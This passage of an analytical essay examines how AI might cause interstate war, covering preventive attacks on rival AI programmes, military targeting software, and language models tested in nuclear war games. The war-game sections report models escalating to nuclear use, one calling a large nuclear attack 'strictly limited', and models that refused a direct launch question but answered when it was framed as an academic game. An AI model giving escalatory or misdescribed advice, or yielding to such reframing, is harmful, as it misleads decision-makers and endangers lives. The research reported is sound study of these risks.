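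The war with Iran has not had this effect on American and Chinese researchers, since China is not fighting in it. But rivalry between the two countries has already begun to separate their AI industries. The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China in return for Nvidia chips and other American technology. Responsible Statecraft likens such conditions to a loyalty test and argues that they helped make Gulf data centres look like part of the American war effort.

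Secrecy can also fail to hide the most important fact, that a program exists. In 1940, American physicists began withholding their papers on nuclear fission so that Germany could not use them. Two years later, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that the leading names in the field had stopped publishing. He concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb and urged Stalin in a letter to build one too. If leading American AI researchers suddenly stopped publishing, Chinese officials might draw a similar conclusion.

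## Would a state attack to stop a rival's AI?

The data centres hit in the Iran war were targets in a conflict that had started for other reasons. In a preventive attack, the AI itself would be the reason to fight. A government would strike because it feared that its rival's AI was about to make the rival too strong to resist. Rendall and colleagues point out that writers since the Greek historian Thucydides have thought that uneven growth between states leads to war. Thucydides believed that Sparta fought Athens because it feared Athens' growing power.

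### How a shift in power can cause a war

In the earlier example, state A had a 0.6 chance of defeating state B in a war over a territory worth 1, and each side would lose 0.1 from the fighting itself. The two could always find a peaceful split that was better for both than war, because their strength was not going to change.

Now let the territory be worth 1 today and another 1 in a later period. A war still reduces each side's total payoff by 0.1, and the winner keeps the territory for both periods. Fighting today is therefore worth 2 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 1.1 to A.

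B is developing AI that will cut A's chance of winning to 0.1 by the later period. A war would then be worth 0.1 − 0.1 = 0 to A, so B could offer A nothing and A would have to accept. The most A can get from peace is the whole territory today and none later, which is worth 1. Attacking now is worth 1.1 to A, so A attacks.

B expects 2 × 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.7 from the war, so the two sides get 1.8 between them, compared with 2 in peace. If B handed over the whole territory today and a fifth of it later, A would get 1.2 and B would get 0.8, and both would be better off than in a war. But B cannot bind itself to give up that fifth once it is strong, which is Fearon's commitment problem. Robert Powell, another political scientist, argued in 2006 that large, rapid shifts in power cause several kinds of war through this problem.

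A attacks only under fairly demanding conditions:

| What A expects | Value of fighting today | Most that peace can give A | Does A attack? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B's AI will cut A's chance of winning to 0.1 | 1.1 | 1 | Yes |
| B's AI will cut A's chance only to 0.3 | 1.1 | 1.2 | No |
| B's AI has a 50% chance of cutting A's chance to 0.1, and otherwise fails | 1.1 | 1.25 | No |
| B's AI will cut A's chance to 0.1, but war costs A 0.3 | 0.9 | 1 | No |

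If B's AI fails, A keeps its 0.6 chance of winning and can expect 0.5 later. So if A thinks the shift has probability *q*, peace is worth up to 1 + 0.5(1 − *q*) to A, and A attacks only if *q* is greater than 0.8. A might also never come to prefer war if its decline took many years, because B could make up for each small loss with a small concession.

Two assumptions make war more likely in this example. The first is that A values the later period as much as the present. If A valued it less than about 83 per cent as much, it would not attack even if it were certain of the shift. The second is that B makes the offer in the later period, so it can give A no more than A could get by fighting. If A could make a final demand instead, it could get 0.2, since B would rather concede that than fight. Peace would then be worth up to 1.2 to A, and A would not attack.

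### RAND's study of preventive attack

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) asked how this reasoning applies to AGI. They assumed that progress towards AGI would continue, without predicting whether it would arrive, and considered what governments might do. RAND later published the work as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*.

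Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter by a co-founder of Anthropic, sets out the study's four variables:

- the shift in power that a state expects
- how well different ways of preventing the shift would work
- what they would cost
- how inevitable conflict with the rival seems, whether that means a war or extreme demands from a rival that has become stronger

According to the study, an attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they expect these changes to come quickly and give the first adopter a lasting advantage. If AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, a state that is behind has time to catch up and less reason to attack.

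The last variable, how inevitable conflict seems, affects A's decision in the same way as doubts about the technology. A loses out only if B's AI works and B then exploits it. If A is 90 per cent sure that the AI will work and 80 per cent sure that B would exploit it, the chance of both is 72 per cent, too low for A to attack. If A were 95 per cent sure that B would exploit it, the chance would be about 86 per cent and A would attack. Whether the same technology leads to war can therefore depend on how hostile the states are.

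Burdette and Demelash examined three scenarios and concluded that the probability of war was low in absolute terms. They also thought a state would be more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one.

The two-period example suggests a reason. Suppose A already has AGI and would win a war today with probability 0.9, but this probability will fall to 0.5 once B has AGI too. Fighting today is worth 2 × 0.9 − 0.1 = 1.7 to A, and peace is worth at most 1 + 0.4 = 1.4. A would attack unless the war cost it more than 0.8, whereas in the original example a cost of just over 0.2 was enough to keep the peace. A state with a monopoly on AGI is more confident of winning, so it will accept a higher cost of war.

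This result is a problem for supporters of a commanding lead. People writing about MAIM mostly imagine China attacking a United States that is pulling ahead. If Burdette and Demelash are right, people should worry at least as much that the leader might attack when its rival starts to catch up.

Burdette, Karl Mueller and two colleagues later wrote an article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* about six ways AI could cause a war, including preventive attack. The article, which RAND summarised in November 2025, concludes that none of the six is likely to trigger a major war directly, because leaders tend to manage crises rather than escalate them and because nuclear weapons discourage aggression. These restraints have worked so far, but they have not yet been tested by a change as fast as an intelligence explosion.

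### How the variables apply to the United States and China

Neither the American nor the Chinese government seems to expect a sudden shift in power large enough to justify a war. China's plans for AI focus mainly on its use in industry. American leaders think they are ahead, so they have no urgent reason to attack. If their lead is only a few months, they also have no monopoly to protect. These expectations could change within months if one country handed its AI research over to AI.

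An attack would also have to prevent more harm to the attacker than it causes. Suppose A only bombs B's data centres, without trying to conquer anything, and B's finished AI would harm A by 0.05 a year for ten years. If the bombing and B's retaliation together harm A by 0.1, A gains only if the bombing delays the AI by more than two years. If they harm A by 0.3, the delay must be longer than six years. China and the United States each have too many AI sites for the other to be confident of causing a delay that long.

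The loss from war could also be far greater than 0.3. Each country can destroy the other's cities, and neither could be sure that the other would treat an attack on its homeland as limited. Losing a nuclear war would be worse than losing the territory in the example, so no plausible gain from a delay would justify a large risk of nuclear war. The main exception is a government that expects its rival's AI to destroy it anyway. Such a government might attack ("roll the iron dice", in a phrase Clark quotes from the RAND study) if it also thought it could avoid a general war.

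The United States and China could try to slow each other's AI development without attacking each other's territory. The United States already does this by restricting chip exports. China could blockade Taiwan, which would interrupt the supply of chips to American companies. China would have other reasons for a blockade, and would itself lose access to Taiwanese chips and other foreign goods, but it would need to cut off only a few factories instead of attacking hundreds of data centres. Rivalry over AI may be more likely to lead to a great-power war through a crisis over Taiwan than through a missile attack on a data centre.

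Peaceful pressure can also create a motive to attack. In the summer of 1941, the United States cut off Japan's oil to stop its expansion in Asia. Japan's leaders calculated that their navy would grow weaker each month as its fuel ran down, and they attacked Pearl Harbor in December. Export controls on chips are much less threatening than an oil embargo, because China makes some chips itself and its armed forces can operate without the best ones. The controls would become more dangerous if Chinese leaders came to believe they were about to give the United States a permanent advantage.

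The American and Chinese governments can change how inevitable conflict seems more easily than they can change the other variables. Their forces have not fought a war against each other since Korea in the 1950s. As long as each government thinks it could live with a stronger rival, it has a good reason to wait.

### The case that the risk is higher

Delaney's *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's theory directly to superintelligence and is more pessimistic. He thinks AI worsens both causes of war in Fearon's theory, private information and the commitment problem.

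Satellites can show roughly how many chips a country has in its data centres, but not which algorithms run on them or how capable the resulting AI is. Delaney expects this to become a bigger problem as developers keep their best models for internal use longer. Good spies inside the leading project would help.

Delaney considers the commitment problem more serious. A country that breaks a treaty today can expect other countries to punish it, for example by cutting trade or military cooperation. Nobody could punish a country with a decisive advantage in this way. Delaney puts the chance that a country would gain such an advantage at more than 50 per cent if it alone developed superintelligence. Its rivals might be willing to let it go ahead if it could guarantee that it would leave them alone and share the wealth, since that would be much better than risking a nuclear war. But it cannot give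 that guarantee, so they might attack before the superintelligence is ready.

Two readers who replied to Delaney think governments would be less alarmed. One, who had investigated the question, puts the chance of a decisive advantage below 10 per cent, because most of the weapons people imagine would not reliably overcome nuclear forces. The other expects superintelligence to look mostly like a harmless commercial product. Its military uses would develop gradually, as they did with computers, and rivals would not see a sudden threat like the atomic bomb. He makes an exception for a country that built enormous robot armies.

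In the two-period example, A would not attack if the chance were only slightly above 50 per cent, because the threshold is 80 per cent. But that threshold depends on A's chance of winning a war today. If that chance were 0.7 instead of 0.6, fighting would be worth 1.3, peace would be worth up to 1 + 0.6(1 − *q*), and A would attack if *q* were above 0.5. Delaney's estimate would then lead to war, while the first reader's would not. Delaney therefore explains well why a state might want to attack, but says much less about whether it could succeed. Doubt about success is the main reason to think that war between the United States and China over AI is unlikely.

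Delaney recommends more openness about AI capabilities, though he warns that openness could backfire if a government learned that its rival was further ahead than it had thought. He also hopes that AI will make lie detection much more reliable, so that leaders could prove they intended to keep their promises. This would help only partly, because a leader who makes a sincere promise can later lose an election or give in to temptation.

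### What states did about rivals' nuclear programmes

Several governments have faced a similar choice about a rival's nuclear weapons. From 1945 to 1949, the United States was the only country with the bomb and could have attacked the Soviet Union to keep its monopoly. Some people wanted at least to threaten war. Bertrand Russell, for example, argued in the late 1940s that the West should use such a threat to make the Soviet Union accept international control of atomic energy.

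American officials continued to debate preventive war after the first Soviet test in 1949. NSC 68, a 1950 policy paper for President Truman, rejected the idea. It argued that an atomic attack would probably not make the Soviet Union surrender, that Soviet forces could still overrun most of Europe and Asia, and that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant. When the secretary of the navy publicly suggested starting a war for the sake of peace in August 1950, the White House disowned his speech. President Eisenhower's administration formally ruled out preventive war in 1954.

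The United States did not use its monopoly on atomic bombs to attack the Soviet Union, which counts against the idea that a state with a monopoly on AGI would probably attack. But the United States had few bombs in the 1940s and could not have won quickly with them. A state whose AI made it confident of a quick victory would not face the same obstacle.

The United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme in 1963 and 1964. President Kennedy's envoy asked the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, whether he would help stop it, but Khrushchev showed no interest. A State Department study concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power enough to justify an attack, and that China could rebuild what the United States destroyed. In September 1964, President Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked attack. China tested its first bomb a month later. The bomb used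 enriched uranium, not the plutonium American analysts had expected, so bombing the sites they knew most about might not have prevented the test.

In 1969, after border fighting with China, a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how Washington would react to a Soviet attack on Chinese nuclear facilities. China already had a small number of nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union did not attack.

In June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor near Baghdad before it began operating. They met little resistance, and Iraq did not retaliate at the time. But Iraq then began a larger, secret programme to enrich uranium, and inspectors discovered its size only after the 1991 Gulf War. Historians still disagree about whether the attack delayed an Iraqi bomb or made Iraq try harder to build one.

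A government can also attack a country to stop a programme that does not exist. After the attacks of September 2001, American leaders promised to strike potential adversaries before they could attack. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 partly because it believed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Investigators later found that Iraq had ended the programme in 1991.

In June 2025, Israel bombed Iran's nuclear sites and killed several of its leading nuclear scientists. The United States then dropped its largest conventional bombs on Fordow, an enrichment plant inside a mountain. According to an early American intelligence assessment, the attacks delayed Iran's nuclear programme by only a few months. The Pentagon later estimated one to two years. International inspectors lost track of about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Eight months later, in February 2026, the United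 States and Israel attacked Iran again, and their targets included the nuclear programme.

These cases suggest that governments attack mainly when they expect that the target cannot do them much harm in return. Neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons. The United States held back from attacking China even before it had a bomb, and the Soviet Union held back afterwards. The attacks that took place caused delays of uncertain length, and at least one state responded by hiding its work better. An attack on American or Chinese AI would target a nuclear-armed state, and no government has yet been willing to attack a nuclear-armed rival's weapons programme. But a few cases cannot prove a rule, especially since leaders may fear superintelligence more than they feared the bomb.

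### Why AI is a different target

A country needs rare materials to build nuclear weapons. *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, points out that enrichment needs dedicated facilities and that nuclear work leaves traces of radiation. AGI needs computing power, electricity and skilled people, which dozens of facilities around the world already have. A government looking for a secret AI project would have to distinguish it from ordinary commercial computing.

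Bombing a data centre would not destroy the AI trained there if its developers had a copy elsewhere. A trained model is a set of numbers, and even a very large one fits on a few storage drives. The developers would lose their chips and some time, but they could load the copy in another data centre. Enriched uranium can also survive an attack, as it may have in Iran, but producing more of it takes much longer than copying a model.

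*Against racing to AGI* argues that threats against large data centres will slow AI development but not stop it permanently, because better algorithms will eventually make such data centres unnecessary. An attacker might have to strike repeatedly.

If a country hid its most advanced work, a rival might also guess wrongly where it was. *Against racing to AGI* describes a state that fires missiles at a data centre because it mistakenly believes its opponent is training a dangerous system inside. The attacker would risk nuclear war without stopping the project. The 2003 invasion of Iraq shows that a government can make this kind of mistake even after years of gathering intelligence.

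Timing the attack would be hard as well. Israel could time its strike on Osirak to come before the reactor started, because an operating reactor was clearly more dangerous than an unfinished one. AI improves in many small steps, so a government might always have a reason to wait for clearer evidence, or might panic over a step that turned out not to matter.

In some ways AI is easier to attack than a nuclear programme. A state can hit a data centre without bombs designed to penetrate a mountain, and it can use cyberattacks without admitting responsibility. But the easiest attacks are also the least likely to stop a rival for long. States may well sabotage each other's AI repeatedly without deciding to start a war over it, although the victim could respond more violently than the saboteur expected.

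The RAND study recommends spreading data centres out, reinforcing them and keeping spares. But, as with Rideout, a rival might attack before the defences are finished.

### Does convincing leaders make an attack more likely?

If an attack depends on what leaders believe about AI, people who persuade governments that AGI will change everything could be making war more likely. Clark calls this a trap for people who work on AI policy. They can tell leaders how powerful AI may become, which could frighten some into attacking, or they can say little and hope that the technology brings stability. He expects most people to say it would be crazy to withhold this from leaders, but he does not think that settles the question.

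A series of exercises at RAND provides some evidence that people with different beliefs about AGI can give opposite advice about the same event. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes how participants advised the US government after the imagined development of an AGI. Those who thought that AGI would give an advantage to whoever had it first wanted a more aggressive response, and wanted it so quickly that the government would have to bypass its normal procedures. The participants also defined AGI differently, which affected how much time they thought they had. This is weak evidence about war, because an exercise has no real casualties and an aggressive response need not be a military attack.

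Researchers would not necessarily make war less likely by staying quiet about AI's power. AI companies already tell governments and investors that their products will transform the world, so leaders will hear about it anyway, though perhaps very late. In the two-period example, a large and sudden shift in power is more dangerous than a gradual one, and so is a sudden change in what a government believes. If Chinese leaders concluded over several years that American AI threatened them, they would have time to protect their nuclear forces, improve their own AI and negotiate. An attack might be one of the few options left if they reached that conclusion only in the last month before an intelligence explosion.

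Whether a state attacks also depends on what its leaders believe about AI. A government that expects superintelligence to give its owner control of the world has a reason to win the race or to attack whoever is winning. A government that also expects the owner to lose control of the superintelligence has less reason to want it. It might still attack a rival that refused to stop, as Hendrycks and his co-authors expect, but it could also offer to stop its own development, which a government set on winning could not do. Researchers who tell leaders about the military advantages of AI but not the risk of losing control therefore increase the danger of a race or an attack.

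Advisers who tell leaders that superintelligence may arrive soon should also tell them that nuclear forces can probably survive it, that bombing data centres would probably delay a rival only briefly, and that the rival may not be racing to build it. Each of these points makes an attack look less worthwhile, even to leaders who think AI is important.

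## Does military AI make wars easier to start and harder to stop?

AI could also make war more likely in disputes that have nothing to do with who is ahead in AI. It could make leaders think they would lose little by fighting, leave them less time to think, or give them bad advice. None of this requires superintelligence, and armies already use AI that could have these effects.

### Fewer soldiers at risk

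Leaders who send soldiers to war may have to answer to voters for the deaths. If machines do more of the fighting, leaders have less reason to hold back. In the bargaining model, lower expected losses also mean that a smaller disagreement about who would win can lead to war. Suppose state A gives itself a 0.6 chance of winning a war over a territory worth 1, and state B gives itself 0.45. These add up to 1.05, so at least one state is slightly too optimistic. If each side expects fighting to bring losses worth 0.1, A needs at least 0.5 of the territory and B needs at least 0.35, so they can still make a deal. If machines cut those losses to 0.02 each, A needs 0.58 and B needs 0.43. That adds up to 1.01, which is more than the whole territory, so they fight.

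Armed drones provide some evidence, because they let a state bomb its enemies without risking a pilot. The political scientists James Igoe Walsh and Marcus Schulzke ran survey experiments with Americans and found more support for attacks by drones than for attacks by ground troops. Replacing piloted aircraft with drones made much less difference, probably because air power had already removed most of the risk to Americans. These experiments measured only what people say about hypothetical wars, but the American campaign in Pakistan is consistent with the results. The United States carried out more than 400 drone strikes there between 2004 and 2018, and it probably would not have sent soldiers across the border that often.

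Drones can also make a crisis less dangerous, because a government may not feel obliged to avenge a machine. Erik Lin-Greenberg, another political scientist, tested this in war games with national security professionals. The players were more willing to send a drone than a piloted aircraft on a risky mission, but they retaliated less if the enemy shot the drone down. In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, Trump approved a retaliatory attack and then called it off, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would be disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft.

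Drones might cause more incidents but make each one less dangerous. If they tripled the number of incidents but made each one only a quarter as likely to lead to serious fighting, the overall danger would fall by about a quarter. This argument works best for surveillance drones. An armed drone that kills people gives the other side deaths to avenge, even if the attacker has lost nobody.

Machines also do not always replace soldiers. Ukraine makes millions of drones, yet its war with Russia still kills tens of thousands of people a year. Both armies use drones to kill more enemy soldiers, and neither has been able to withdraw its own soldiers.

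A war can also harm a country and its leaders in ways that machines do not prevent. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that Iran was still attacking American forces and oil tankers almost nine months after the war began. Trump and Vice President JD Vance have acknowledged that the war probably contributed to their party's defeats in the November elections. Voters can evidently punish leaders for a long war even when the military relies heavily on machines, but only after the war has started.

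The hope of a quick victory may therefore matter more than the number of soldiers at risk. The Brookings essay on AI and the risk of war warns that AI could make leaders think they can win quickly by killing the enemy's leadership. In the first 24 hours of the Iran war, American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, but his son took over and the war went on. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that leaders have confused the speed and scale of their attacks with victory. Targeting software, he said, finds as many valuable targets as possible but does not address whether hitting them will win the war.

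### Targeting in Gaza, Ukraine and Iran

Most military AI in current wars is decision support, software that sorts information and recommends targets or actions for people to approve. In Gaza, the Israeli army has used two such systems, Gospel and Lavender. In 2024, Israeli intelligence officers told the magazine *+972* that Lavender had marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants and was wrong about 10 per cent of the time. They also said they sometimes spent only about 20 seconds on a target before approving it.

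The army denied using AI to identify militants and described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) also argues that reports that decisions took only seconds were probably wrong, and that the army's use of Lavender reflected how much certainty its commanders required before an attack. If this is right, the commanders chose how much risk of error to accept, but the software let them apply that choice to far more people.

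Ukraine uses systems called Delta, GIS Arta and Kropyva to combine data from battlefield sensors and recommend actions. Commanders can search the combined data instead of piecing together separate reports.

The main American system is the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. According to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026), the Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to help analysts search drone footage. Maven now also combines satellite images with information about enemy and friendly forces, and can suggest how to attack a target. Before the Iran war, 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it to do the kind of targeting that had needed more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. By September 2026, more than 100,000 personnel were using Maven (Harper, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, 2026).

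American forces hit more than 13,000 targets in Iran in 38 days, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads the US command for the region, said AI had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds. His spokesman told Bloomberg that AI initially screened data and human analysts checked the results (Manson, 2026, *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations*).

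Careful checking takes time, and the more targets there are, the less time there is for each. The American total averages about 340 targets a day. Twenty people working eight hours each could spend an average of 28 minutes of one person's time on each target. On the first day, with more than 1,000 targets, they would have had less than ten minutes for each. The real staff was probably much larger, and planners may have chosen many of the first day's targets long before. But if an army uses AI to find ten times as many targets without adding people to check them, each target gets a tenth of the time.

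There is little public evidence of how accurate the American system was. Newsmax reports that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on its performance, and a count of targets does not show how many were correct. After a deadly strike on a school in Minab, Iran, a Ukrainian drone developer said the attack exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare (Livingstone, 2026, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*). His comment does not establish that AI chose the school or that a slower process would have spared it.

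### When people trust a machine too much or too little

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British jet and an American one, killing three airmen. The Patriot's computer had misidentified the British jet as a missile, and the crew had little time to question the identification. In a crisis between nuclear powers, a similar mistake could start a war.

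People can also be wrong to ignore a machine. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

Kahn and colleagues tested both errors in an experiment with 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point. The cadets had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received advice, sometimes wrong, that was presented as coming from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Kahn and colleagues compared the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries.

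The cadets changed their answers to follow wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of the trials analysed, compared with 9 per cent for the public. In trials where the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were about 8 and 18 per cent after adjusting for differences between the groups. The cadets were almost twice as likely to change their answer if they had heard that the adviser was well tested. But both groups failed to follow correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials.

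This is encouraging evidence that training may help soldiers resist bad advice, though Kahn and colleagues cannot show that training caused the difference. The public took the test in 2022, three years before the cadets. Nobody's life depended on the answers, and the experiment did not test whether people miss a threat because the machine does not mention it. Earlier research found that people make more of these errors with a machine that is almost always right, so a better system may leave its users less prepared for its rare mistakes.

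An officer's willingness to resist bad advice also helps little if the army's rules discourage officers from resisting. Kahn and colleagues point out that an army could, through its official procedures, tell soldiers to trust AI more than its accuracy justifies. An army in a hurry might write such rules because human checks slow it down.

### The Soviet "dead hand"

In the early 1980s, Soviet leaders feared that American missiles could kill them before they could order retaliation. They built a system called Perimeter, better known in the West as the "dead hand", which entered service in 1985. According to later accounts by people who knew the system, the leadership would activate it in a crisis. Sensors would then look for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, such as flashes, shock waves and radiation. If the sensors detected these signs and contact with the military high command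 was lost, a few officers in a deep bunker could launch rockets that would fly across the country and transmit launch orders to the remaining nuclear missiles.

The Soviet Union reportedly considered a version of Perimeter without the officers but did not build it. So the system automated much of the retaliation process but left the last decision to people.

The system could have made a mistaken war less likely. Leaders who received an uncertain warning could activate it and wait, because they knew their forces would retaliate even if the leaders died. But it would also have left a decision about nuclear war to a few isolated officers, who could not ask anyone whether the sensors were right.

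Automated retaliation may also deter attacks better, because the enemy cannot hope that a frightened or merciful leader will hold back. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that automation can make nuclear threats more credible for this reason. Automation can overcome the commitment problem by binding a state in advance to carry out its threat. The Soviet Union gave up much of this benefit by keeping Perimeter secret.

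An AI version of Perimeter, the Soviet nuclear retaliation system, could be more dangerous if it acted earlier. Perimeter was supposed to wait for nuclear explosions, which are hard to mistake for anything else. An AI that looked for preparations for an attack would have to interpret troop movements, radio traffic and satellite images, which can all have innocent explanations. Seven of the nine nuclear powers have said that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but AI could still shape what those people believe.

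### Language models in war games

Large language models, the AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can summarise a crisis and suggest what to do next. Researchers have tested the models' judgement by having them play governments in war games.

*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an early experiment that Rivera and colleagues published in 2024. Five models, all now several generations old, played eight imaginary nations in a 14-day game. Each game began either in peace, with an invasion or with a cyberattack, and the nations chose from 27 actions that ranged from negotiation to war. All five models escalated, sometimes suddenly, and the researchers found no pattern that would predict when. The experiment had no human players for comparison, so the results cannot show whether the models were more aggressive than people would have been.

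Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) made that comparison in *Human vs. Machine*. They asked 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, to act as advisers to an American president during a crisis near Taiwan. In the first part, Chinese militia boats surrounded American warships, and the teams decided how far to use a new AI weapon. In the second, the weapon had misfired and killed Chinese crew members. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o then simulated teams facing the same choices, with 80 games for each version of the experiment.

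The models' choices often matched the experts'. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. The figure was ten for GPT-4 and nine for GPT-4o. All three models were more likely than the experts to order troops to hold fire unless fired upon, the more cautious choice. But GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more likely to let the AI weapon pick targets, and all three models tended to choose increasing weapons production after the accident.

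GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese vessels more often when its instructions included the president's priorities, even though one of them was to avoid escalation. It may have put more weight on the first priority, protecting American lives. The models were also poor at imitating different people. They behaved much the same whether the simulated players were pacifists or "aggressive sociopaths", and their imaginary team members agreed with each other too readily. The experts, in turn, failed to adjust their choices significantly to how accurate the AI weapon was or how well trained its crew was.

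### Payne's nuclear crises

Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran longer games between newer models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two imaginary nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War United States and Soviet Union. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, making 21 games and 329 turns. In each turn, both leaders announced what they intended to do and then secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

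In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. Strategic weapons are meant for the enemy's homeland, and the models were much more reluctant to use those:

| Model | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Games in which it at least threatened a strategic strike | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
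| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

No model made a concession, even when it was losing badly. The most peaceful action any of them chose was to return to its starting position. After a nuclear threat or attack, the opponent reduced its aggression only 25 per cent of the time.

GPT-5.2 was cautious in games without a deadline and lost all of them, but it won 75 per cent of games with one, often by escalating sharply when it was about to lose. An army that tested this model only in slow crises might be badly surprised by its advice in a fast one.

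The rules of the game explain part of these results. The side that escalated more in a turn gained territory, and a large enough gain won the game. A model that made a concession would therefore usually lose territory and get nothing in return. The game ended in mutual destruction only if both sides chose all-out nuclear war in the same turn, whereas a real government that attacked first would still have to fear the other side's surviving missiles. Some instructions also encouraged risk, such as a warning to a rising power that its opportunity might not come again.

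Two of the three all-out nuclear wars were accidents. To imitate technical failures and misunderstandings, the game sometimes replaced a leader's choice with a more aggressive one, and this happened to GPT-5.2 twice. Even so, GPT-5.2's own choices were extreme both times, including a large nuclear attack that it described as "strictly limited".

### A test without an opponent

The models appeared more restrained in a much larger study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), which tested eight American and Chinese models on 151 expert-written scenarios. The researchers varied details such as which country the model was advising and asked each question five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. In a crisis, the models could recommend no escalation, or the threat or use of conventional or nuclear force.

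Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of its answers on crises, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. The models recommended nuclear threats more often, in about 8 to 22 per cent of answers. On average, they chose a nuclear threat or attack in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and in 10 per cent when advising the United States. The difference may partly reflect the countries' real policies, so it is not necessarily bias.

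The two studies seem to contradict each other partly because Jensen and colleagues count single answers, while Payne counts whole games, which lasted about 16 turns on average. A model that used nuclear weapons in 2 per cent of its turns would use them at least once in about 28 per cent of 16-turn games (1 − 0.98<sup>16</sup>). The models in Payne's games did so in 64 to 86 per cent, so the number of turns explains only part of the gap. The rest is probably because the opponent in Payne's games kept escalating and the rules rewarded a model for going further.

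The most practical finding may be that the advice was inconsistent. All five answers were the same for only 43 per cent of the crisis questions. For 24 per cent, a model recommended a nuclear threat or attack in some answers and a non-nuclear option in others. An official who wanted support for a nuclear threat could sometimes get it by asking again.

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) tested nine models on the same decision in a fictional conflict and varied only the language. Jensen and colleagues report that some of the models recommended a nuclear attack much less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. Several also refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch, but all nine answered when the question was framed as a move in an academic game.

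### Would governments follow this advice?

A war game can show that a model gives dangerous or inconsistent advice under certain conditions, but not how often a government would face those conditions or follow the advice. Real leaders can call their rival, consult allies or wait for more information, and a multiple-choice test leaves out most of these options. When Jensen and colleagues let models reject the listed options on a sample of questions, the models did so in 14 of 24 answers on arms control, and all 14 proposed conditional cooperation.

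The models in these studies also lack the documents, instructions and safeguards that an army might add. Those additions could make the advice safer or more aggressive, so an army would have to test the system it planned to use. A president who ordered a nuclear attack would be risking his own country and family, and Payne suggests that models may be readier to use nuclear weapons because they do not feel this fear. He also concedes that we have only 80 years of experience with nuclear weapons, so people may be less restrained than their record suggests.

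AI advice is probably most dangerous for smaller decisions, such as whether to put forces on alert or issue a threat. Leaders would think hard before following a machine's advice to start a nuclear war, but they might accept its advice to send a warning. Several such steps could lead two countries into a crisis neither had planned. The studies so far are a good reason not to let language models make these decisions alone, but they are weak evidence that AI advice will make war more common.

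### Could AI prevent a mistaken war?

In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system gave warning of five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more missiles. He was right. Sunlight reflected from clouds had set off the alarm. AI might catch such errors by comparing satellite data with radar, weather and earlier false alarms faster than any officer could.

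Because real attacks are so rare, AI could make warnings much more reliable by reducing a false alarm rate that is already low. Suppose that an attack comes on one in 1,000 days of crisis, and that a warning system detects 99 per cent of attacks but also gives a false alarm on 1 per cent of the other days. In 100,000 such days, it would detect 99 attacks and raise 999 false alarms, so only about 9 per cent of its warnings would be real. If AI cut the false alarms to about ten, about 91 per cent of the warnings would be real.

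But nobody can test such a system on records of real nuclear missile attacks, because none has ever happened. An officer who had learned to trust the improved system might also be less likely than Petrov to question one of the ten remaining false alarms.

AI could also help governments understand each other's intentions, as Kreps hopes. Payne's games offer mixed evidence for this. The models usually predicted their opponents' actions fairly well, but they could be badly wrong at critical moments. In two games, Gemini predicted from GPT-5.2's past restraint that it would stop short of nuclear war, just before GPT-5.2 launched a devastating attack. A person might have made the same mistake, but a leader might be slower to doubt an AI system whose forecasts had usually been right.

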